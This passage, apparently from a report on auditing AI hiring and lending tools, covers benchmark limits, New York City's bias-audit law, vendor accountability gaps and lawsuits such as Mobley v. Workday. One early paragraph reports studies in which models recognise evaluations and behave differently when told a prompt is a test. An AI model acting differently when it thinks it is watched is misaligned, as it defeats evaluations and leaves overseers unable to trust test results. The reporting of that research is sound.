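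A poor score is a warning that the model uses stereotypes to fill in missing information, but a good score is much less informative. In tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 98% of these ambiguous questions correctly and still steered white candidates towards the executive job. BBQ rewards a model for declining to judge, whereas a CV screener has to judge every applicant. The screener usually has plenty of relevant information, and the risk is that a name changes how much weight the model gives to it. An employer also cannot calculate an impact ratio from a BBQ score, because the score doesn't include a selection rate.

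Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise an evaluation. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a different sort of bias, the influence of a model's own values on its answers, and found that it fell sharply in almost all models when they were told the prompt was part of an evaluation. Most of those models showed little sign of recognising a test without being told, and the experiment did not measure differences between groups. The result is still a good reason for a company to test with real CVs and its normal prompt, which are harder to tell from ordinary work than a list of benchmark questions.

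### What developers publish

Developers of leading models almost always publish scores for general abilities such as mathematics and programming. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index examined seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that most had no published results on most of the shared benchmarks for responsible AI. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. BBQ was the only benchmark listed for fairness and bias, and most of the others tested security or factual accuracy.

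Stanford HAI notes that developers test for bias internally but rarely report the results in a form that outsiders can compare. It also accepts that no single score could cover fairness, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Disclosure in general has worsened. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on training data and on the effects of models in use.

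Paired results for common tasks such as CV screening, published with the exact prompts, would help a buyer more than further BBQ scores, which would add only a little. A company could repeat the tests, then see what changes when it adds its own job adverts and instructions. Anyone who can use a model can run such tests without the developer's help, as Gao and colleagues did with 14 models.

A company should keep its test pairs and rerun them whenever the developer replaces the model. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, Black names in 2024 and neither in 2026, so results for one version don't reliably predict results for the next.

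## Who checks a system that one company sells and another uses

To measure bias in a system it has bought, a company needs to know the model's results, which groups its applicants belong to and the cut-off it applied. Different firms often hold this information. Pymetrics held the models and the scores, but could ask applicants about race only if the employer agreed. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some employers may already have collected that information when people first applied. Such an employer could have counted the recommendations by race when pymetrics could not, but had little reason to if it believed pymetrics had already removed the bias.

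### How a gap falls between companies

Many hiring systems combine products from several vendors. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that products that look unbiased on their own can discriminate once an employer connects them.

Suppose one vendor sells a parser, which turns CVs into database records, and another sells a model that ranks the records. The parser often misses dates written in a foreign format. The ranking model treats missing dates as a long career break and deducts enough points to put the applicant below this employer's cut-off.

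| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would pass with a complete record | 50 | 50 |
| Share whose dates the parser misses | 4% | 30% |
| Pass in the combined system | 48 | 35 |

The impact ratio is 35 / 48 = 0.73. The ranking vendor tested its model on complete records and found a ratio of 1.0. The parser's vendor doesn't reject anyone, and the employer applies the same cut-off to everyone. All three could honestly say they had found no bias in their own part.

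This employer could find the gap by counting its final results by group, without seeing any code, so Sharma and Molamohammadi go too far in claiming that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. Finding the cause and fixing it is harder. The first vendor could change the parser to read foreign dates, the second could stop penalising missing ones, and the employer could lower its cut-off. But unless a contract assigns the repair, each can wait for the others to act. The paper draws on published research and legal texts rather than observation of companies, so it is better evidence of how responsibility can be left unassigned than of how often this happens.

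American employment law places most of the responsibility on the employer, although *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending lawsuit, may extend more of it to vendors. Employers often receive only a general summary of how a tool works. When results look biased, vendors tend to describe their technology as neutral and blame the employer's settings. A recruitment platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed may also hold the applicant data that an audit needs and have no obligation to share it.

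### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It bans employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can request a different process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it. The city passed the law in 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it, and the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives 5 July 2023 as the date its rules took effect.

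The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a model's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25% therefore needs an audit. A second employer that uses the same model on the same kind of applicant, but gives the score and the interview 40% each, does not need an audit and, unlike the first, does not have to publish anything.

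The auditor must not have a financial stake in the company or in the outcome. All the duties fall on the employer, so a vendor can refuse to take part and cite trade secrets.

The audit has to report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. The ratio compares groups' selection rates if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scored above the median score for everyone in the data if the tool scores them. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on a low one.

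This measure can make a tool look fairer than it is in use, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the ratio was 0.69 when the employer admitted only the top tenth of group A. If the groups were equally large, an audit that used the median of all their scores combined would report a ratio of 0.85.

Employers can also share an audit. According to the National Law Review's summary, the final rules let an employer rely on data pooled from several employers if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a gap at one employer, just as combining jobs can hide a gap in one job. If an employer with a ratio of 0.5 supplies 1% of the applicants from each group, and the other employers have no gap, that employer can still publish a ratio of about 0.99.

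If there are too few real results for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might. Over two weeks in late 2023, they checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

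The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have sent its notices by email or put its report where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Sharma and Molamohammadi treat the 5% as the share of employers that posted required reports, but nobody knows how many had to post one. The sample also came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

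Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that employers had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. These employers had a financial motive. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the plaintiff.

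If employers mostly publish good results, public reports will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. People who worked in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. This is the opinion of people who sell audits, but they had also seen the unpublished results.

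### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all the audits the researchers could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter auditing, but the team published its data and code so others can check the work.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and nine in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of being low, 46% of audits will contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios may also be due to chance, particularly in small groups. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

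Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores have the same expected distribution in every group, so an audit of them will find a disparity only by chance, whether or not the tool is biased.

Real data could be nearly as uninformative when employers pooled it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to contain some results from the same analyses. Pooling may make this legal, but a reader of JetBlue's report can't tell how many of the applicants had applied to JetBlue. In 62% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

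In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with no recorded group belonged to the same one:

lowest possible selection rate = selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

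Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 90 of 200 known applicants from group B, or 45%. The published ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.9. Another 100 applicants didn't state their group. If all of them belong to B, its true selection rate is between 90 / 300 = 30% and 190 / 300 = 63%, depending on how many of them the tool selected. A's rate is still 50%, so the ratio could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.27.

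By this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. But the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group, and the share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that they were distributed across groups like the known applicants. An employer can narrow the range further because it knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 48 of them, at most 52 can be rejected members of B. B's lowest possible rate is then 90 / 252 = 36%, and the ratio is at least 0.71.

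The reports were also hard to track from year to year. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous year's results.

### Enforcement, and what the city has changed

The city relied on complaints to find violations, which is a weak method when applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" after auditing it for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP had found one problem in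 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. In DCI Consulting's summary of the audit, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement. Their firm has an interest in employers believing this, because it produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

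DCWP has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November. Its commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine was emphasising the enforcement of existing laws at the time of a City Council hearing on AI in October. The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

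These changes should make it riskier to ignore the law, but they do not address null compliance, because the 2023 rules still let an employer decide for itself whether its tool is covered. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

### Duties to test elsewhere

Few other places require a bias test, and two of the best-known laws have changed since companies began preparing for them.

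| Place | In force | Does the law require a test for bias? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Since 5 July 2023 | Yes, a yearly independent audit of hiring and promotion tools |
| European Union | From 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems | Yes, the developer must examine its data for bias |
| Colorado | From 1 January 2027 | No |
| California | Since 1 October 2025 | No, but testing counts as evidence |
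| Illinois | Since 1 January 2026 | No |

Under the EU's AI Act, deployers will have to monitor a high-risk system in use, and some of them, mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers, must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were originally due in August 2026, but the amendment that widened permission to use sensitive data also postponed them. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the Act requires bias detection without naming a measure. A vendor and a deployer could each comply using measures that conflict.

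Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required impact assessments and a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one that relies on notices, explanations and human review. Compliance guides written before the replacement describe duties that no longer exist.

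California's rules extend the state's existing ban on employment discrimination to automated decisions. They apply to employers with five or more staff and cover tools such as CV screeners and online games, according to DCI Consulting (2026). An employer accused of discrimination can cite its bias tests in its defence, and a lack of testing can count against it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg therefore advises employers to document their testing.

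Illinois bans employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell people when they use it. JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations* recommends auditing as a precaution, and suggests involving lawyers to keep the results confidential. DLA Piper gives New York employers similar advice. Such an audit may well lead an employer to fix a problem, but applicants and researchers will probably never see the results.

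New York State has also made employers potentially liable for AI tools with unequal effects. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers can defend themselves by showing that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no other practice would meet that need with a less discriminatory effect. This would be hard to show without any measurements.

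### What a buyer should ask

A buyer can learn more from a few specific questions than from asking whether a tool has passed an audit.

| Ask the vendor for | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| Results for the buyer's kind of job, at the cut-off it plans to use | Whether a good overall ratio hides a gap in similar jobs. A vendor with only pooled results cannot rule this out. |
| The groups covered, and any left out as too small | Which kinds of bias nobody has looked for. A report on race and sex says nothing about age or disability. |
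| The number of people with no recorded group, and how many of them the tool selected | How far the true ratios could be from the published ones. |
| The date, the model version and the source of the data | Whether the audit concerns the product on sale, and whether it used real applicants. |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, what other work it does for the vendor, and whether it has ever failed a tool | How much the auditor stood to lose by reporting a bad result. |
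| The right to export scores and rerun the model | Whether the buyer can check the claims itself, and test again after an update. |

Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. Its clients may just not have published their failures, so it is worth asking the auditor directly whether it has ever failed a tool.

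Even if the vendor gives good answers, the employer still needs a contract. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that it specify who repairs bias in the training data and who repairs bias caused by the employer's settings, how quickly, and at whose expense. The vendor should announce updates in advance, and both companies should record which version and cut-off produced each decision. In the example of the foreign dates, these records would let the companies rerun the rejected CVs and find where they lost points.

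A small company may lack the bargaining power to get all this. If the vendor refuses to allow retesting, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the buyer can still insist on receiving each applicant's result and count the results by group itself.

### The case for compulsory audits

Business groups object to the cost and the uncertainty. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce told New York's City Council that its latest AI bills would burden companies without matching benefits for consumers. In its testimony on the whole package, rather than on bias audits, the Chamber asked the council to regulate clearly defined high-risk uses and to set standards before enforcing them (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU's Act, so the complaint about breadth has little force here. The complaint about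 standards is stronger, because Local Law 144 leaves the auditor to decide how to access the system, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

Cost is a problem for small employers, who may have to hire an auditor to examine a tool they barely understand. Pooling audits spreads the expense but produces the least useful results. It would be better for the vendor to pay for a thorough independent test of the model and for each employer to count its own selections by group, which costs little if the employer already has the group data.

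False reassurance is a more serious danger. An employer that believes claims that its software is unbiased may stop looking for bias, whereas one with no audit at least knows that nobody has checked. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Early news reports said that companies would have to prove their software was not sexist or racist, which the law has never required.

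About half of the published audits still contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so they were not all whitewash. Researchers could expose the random test data and copied results only because the law made companies publish their audits. Without it, most of these audits would probably have stayed private or never taken place. No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that null compliance makes it impossible to find out.

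The evidence therefore supports redesigned compulsory audits more than it supports Local Law 144 as it stands. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, that the agency keep every report in one public place, and that audits measure gaps at all cut-offs and for more groups. Registration alone would miss employers who say they are exempt, so the city could also require them to file a short statement of which tools they use and why they think the law doesn't apply.

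Employers would still have a reason to hide bad results, because those results can be used against them in court. A city or state could offer some legal protection to employers that publish a low ratio and correct the cause by a set date. New York's law has no such protection, so an employer that publishes a bad result may take a greater legal risk than one that publishes nothing.

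## What follows when bias was not measured

People who lose a job, a home, a loan or a benefit because of a biased system rarely find out. Most employers send a short rejection without a reason, so applicants can't tell from it whether bias affected the decision.

Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, and the groups are equally suitable. It rejects 60 of every 100 applicants from B, but would reject only 40 if it treated them like applicants from A. Bias accounts for about 20 of the 60 rejections, but none of the 60 people can tell whether it caused their own. They would need to know how the other applicants fared, and only the employer and its vendor can count those results.

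Few people sue over AI bias. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, gives two likely reasons: many applicants don't know that an employer used AI, and suing over new technology is complicated.

### A lender that had not tested its model

Refused borrowers have slightly more information, because American lenders must state their main reasons for a refusal. But a reason such as "insufficient credit history" doesn't show how often the lender turns down other groups.

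In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. Her office alleged that Earnest had never tested its lending models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, which, according to the attorney general, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until 2023 Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. No court ruled on the allegations.

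A graduate refused by Earnest could not have discovered the effect of the college default rate, because finding it requires comparing many applicants from many colleges. Earnest could have looked for it by inferring applicants' race from their names and addresses. It could also have rerun old applications with only the college's default rate changed and counted how many decisions flipped.

### Disparate-impact law, step by step

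An applicant who sues for disparate impact doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a Courthouse News report, describes how a case under it has traditionally worked:

1. The applicant shows a significant gap between groups and the specific practice that caused it.
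2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives the example of a rule that staff must be able to lift 100 pounds. Suppose 300 of 400 men and 60 of 200 women pass the test. The pass rates are 75% and 30%, which give an impact ratio of 0.4, easily low enough for the first step. If the employer's shipping records show that no parcel weighs more than 60 pounds, the employer loses at the second step. If a few parcels do weigh 100 pounds, the rule may survive until the applicant points out that a £200 trolley would move them. A 60-pound test that 95% of men and 80% of women pass would then serve the same purpose with a ratio of 0.84.

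With a hiring model, each step depends on records that somebody has to keep.

| Step | Records that matter | If nobody kept them |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | Each applicant's group, score and result, with the cut-off in force | The applicant may be unable to show a gap, and the employer can't rule one out |
| Business need | Evidence that scores predict performance in the job | The employer has little to defend the model with |
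| Alternative | Results of other versions and cut-offs on the same applicants | Neither side knows whether a fairer version would have worked |

The applicant has to prove the first step, so missing records can protect an employer. The EEOC guidelines limit this advantage. Federal agencies may infer that a selection process had an adverse impact if the employer has not kept the required data on it and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the local labour market. This provision will end if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines.

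### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched case of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, and that none hired him. He says the insurer Unum rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise turned him down for a job much like the one he already did there as a contractor.

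Mobley's CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, so software could infer his race, sex and approximate age. He claims that Workday's tools were trained on biased data, and that personality tests used with them screen out people with depression. The complaint also mentions "pymetrics", apparently the vendor of the hiring games, but nothing connects Mobley's rejections to the positions where researchers found adverse impact.

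Workday replied that it is a software company and employs none of these applicants. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected that defence. The federal statutes on employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. A company that makes spreadsheets is not an agent just because an employer uses one to sort applicants by birth date, since the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

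She tested the argument on a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they have not discriminated on purpose, and if the vendor isn't liable either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted this outcome. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. At that stage a judge must accept the facts alleged in a complaint as true, so she decided only that these claims were plausible.

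#### What a hundred rejections prove

Mobley was rejected more than 100 times by companies in different industries that all used Workday. Judge Lin compared this to a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing at one employer. One rejection would not have been enough to infer a disparity. In an earlier case against Uber, a court refused to infer one from a single driver's dismissal.

Comparing Mobley's 100 rejections with the average offer rate can overstate the statistical evidence of bias. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications independently had that chance of success, the probability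 of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. But if the jobs he wanted made offers to only 2% of applicants, it would be about 13%. The applications were also not independent, because the same person sent them all with the same work history.

Mobley's hundred failed applications are a good reason to look at the data. To learn whether race, age or disability contributed, someone has to compare him with similar applicants from other groups, and he doesn't have their records.

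#### The age collective

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. People have to join a collective action, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that this kind of certification is preliminary and lets both sides gather evidence. The defendant then usually asks the court to break up the collective, and the judge looks more closely.

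Workday objected that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. According to People Matters, Judge Lin answered that the difficulties "do not appear insurmountable" and that a large number would simply reflect how many people Workday was accused of harming.

Establishing who belonged to the collective was harder. It covers people whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and each employer decides whether to switch those features on. Mobley's lawyers wanted applicants to pick the employers they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. Workday said that publishing the list would hurt its business. HR Dive reported in August 2025 that Judge Lin required Workday to give the names of employers that had enabled the features to an outside administrator, who would check each person's eligibility. More than 15,000 people have since joined, many of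 whom could not have known on their own whether the software had assessed them.

#### The rulings of 2026

By 2026 Mobley had three co-plaintiffs, and the case had grown to include sex discrimination and claims under California law. An order in March attracted a lot of coverage, but the employment lawyer Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that it had changed very little.

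The order of 29 May matters more for anyone interested in measurement. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe how Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dealt with the plaintiffs' requests for data:

- Workday could withhold its bias tests. Its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them.
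- Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand the data from them.
- Workday did have to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it hires with the same tools it sells.

Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the applicant data. Workday and these customers were each referring the plaintiffs to the other, and Judge Beeler could only encourage everyone to work it out. The workforce reports are a poor substitute for that data because the standard federal form counts employees by race, sex and type of job, but leaves out rejected applicants and doesn't record age.

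In June, Judge Lin allowed the California claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state, so people who live and apply for work elsewhere may be able to sue it under California law. Judge Lin also allowed a claim that the software can treat signs of medical leave or recovery as proxies for illness. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans without ruling on its merits, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

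#### The latest filings

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the AI reproduces old biases. Workday disputes this.

Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the classes and filing a motion to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that the three disputed features came from two different companies, were trained on different data and work differently for each customer. It also says there is no evidence for most of the 15,000 people that the AI scored them.

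Workday points to declarations in which members of the collective describe applying to 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and to nearly 500 that had not, and report being rejected or hearing nothing from both groups. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people joined the collective after employers had turned them down and so would report rejections from almost anywhere. A useful comparison would include all applicants to both groups of employers and check whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants was wider where the feature was on, or whether it widened after an employer switched it on.

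The plaintiffs have not made that comparison either. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages, and that the expert declined to say what caused the gaps. This is a serious weakness nearly four years into the case, because the age claim is the only one with a certified group. The plaintiffs might be able to estimate ages from graduation years if they can get the CVs.

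No court has found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone, and the hearing on 9 March 2027 concerns only whether applicants may sue together. If Judge Lin breaks up the collective, its members can still sue separately, but each would have to pay for a case in which their own rejections prove very little.

Courts also disagree about whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Judge Lin held in a footnote to her 2024 order that they can, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can. Even where courts allow applicants' claims, employers have an easier defence than under Title VII, because they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

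### Kistler v. Eightfold

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, avoid having to prove a pattern of bias. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that they rely on consumer-reporting law and allege that Eightfold's tools profile and score applicants without adequate disclosure.

Congress passed the main federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in 1970 to regulate companies that compile reports on people. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy, and the person can dispute mistakes in it. If an applicant's score counts as such a report, Eightfold and its customers would have to give applicants the same rights. The plaintiffs don't need to know anyone else's race or result to make this claim. For wilful violations, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000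 per person without proof of loss, so a class of one million people could claim at least $100 million.

The case is about disclosure, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not show that Eightfold's scores are biased, but it could make bias easier to find. One applicant who sees a score of 2 out of 5 cannot tell whether the system scores some groups lower than others. If several thousand applicants shared their scores, ages and the jobs they applied for, a researcher could compare the scores of older and younger people who applied for similar jobs. Volunteers are not a random sample, so a gap in their scores would be a reason to demand the full records, but would not measure the gap among all applicants.

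### The federal retreat

While these cases have been going through the courts, the federal government has stopped bringing similar ones. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In September the EEOC ordered its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations.

One of these began with a complaint by Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, who said that delivery quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this was harder on women. Cross sued the EEOC for dropping the investigation. A federal judge dismissed the suit in November 2025, ruling that she had no standing to challenge the agency's priorities, and suggested she sue Amazon directly. Maatman and colleagues, lawyers who defend employers, call this a win for companies but advise them to keep auditing because private lawsuits remain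 possible.

A private lawsuit is a slower way to get data than an EEOC investigation. The EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates, but Mobley had to survive a motion to dismiss before he could ask for any. Two years later, a judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, when it issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office regards unequal effects as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", not as a wrong in themselves, in a passage quoted by Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). The argument is that an employer that fears liability for unequal effects will choose people by race to avoid them, and the Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers to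 do so. According to Knappenberger, the office issued the opinion in response to a Supreme Court ruling a week earlier on Alabama's electoral maps, in which the justices faulted a lower court for not considering whether lawmakers had acted in good faith.

The opinion would change each part of a disparate-impact case:

| | Traditional approach | Office of Legal Counsel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the gap | A specific practice caused it | The applicant must rule out outside factors and other practices |
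| Business need | The employer must justify the practice | Tests and background checks are presumed job-related, and a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful |
| Alternative | A less discriminatory one exists | It must also serve the employer's purpose equally well |

The concern about pressure has some basis. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.7 can pay for an expensive study to show that its test predicts job performance, or it can quietly pass a few more people from the disadvantaged group. Passing more people is cheaper, and it is illegal if the employer chooses them by race. But the guidelines accept a gap if the test is valid, and an employer can also change the test for everyone.

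The opinion would also give a company little legal reason to find out whether its screening games predict anything, because they would be presumed job-related. Applicants would need measurement more, because they would have to separate the model's effect from those of the job advert and the recruiters, and then show that another version works equally well. They could hardly do this without running the vendor's model.

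The opinion gives the government's view of the law. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that it is neither a judicial finding nor a change in legislation, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that it does not end private or state claims. Courts may eventually adopt or reject its reasoning.

Several states, including Illinois, have moved in the opposite direction. Under a Connecticut act in force since October 2026, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest such rule in any state, but it may change little in practice, since Judge Lin had already refused to treat software differently from a human agent under federal law. The act also says that the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing when it assesses a claim, but the commission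 doesn't have to, so testing doesn't guarantee a company protection.

### What bias has cost companies

Known settlements over biased software have been small by the standards of large companies. Earnest paid $2.5 million. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle a lawsuit by Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers. The renters said the score counted their debts and credit history but ignored the voucher, which typically pays most of the rent. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to stop scoring applicants who use vouchers and to have an outside body validate any new score. It could have commissioned such a test before landlords began using the original score to turn people away.

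A company pays legal fees on top of any settlement, and pays them even if it wins. Withdrawing a system also wastes the money spent on building it, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm that disadvantaged women, an episode that Mobley's complaint cites. Overlooking good applicants may cost a company more than any of these, but the loss never appears in its accounts because nobody knows how well the rejected people would have performed.

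The consultancy EY published a much larger estimate of the damage in October 2025. It surveyed 975 senior executives at large companies, and 53% reported harm from biased outputs. Nearly all reported financial losses from AI-related risks, averaging about $4.4 million. That figure covers every kind of risk, including breaches of regulations and missed environmental targets, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from bias.

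These are executives' own reports, gathered by a firm that sells advice on the subject. "Biased outputs" could also mean a sales forecast that always comes out too high. The 53% is especially hard to believe as a measure of discrimination, because so few companies seem to compare their results by group. Some of the executives EY surveyed may have been guessing, and others may have had biased systems without knowing it.

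### Does measuring raise or lower the legal risk?

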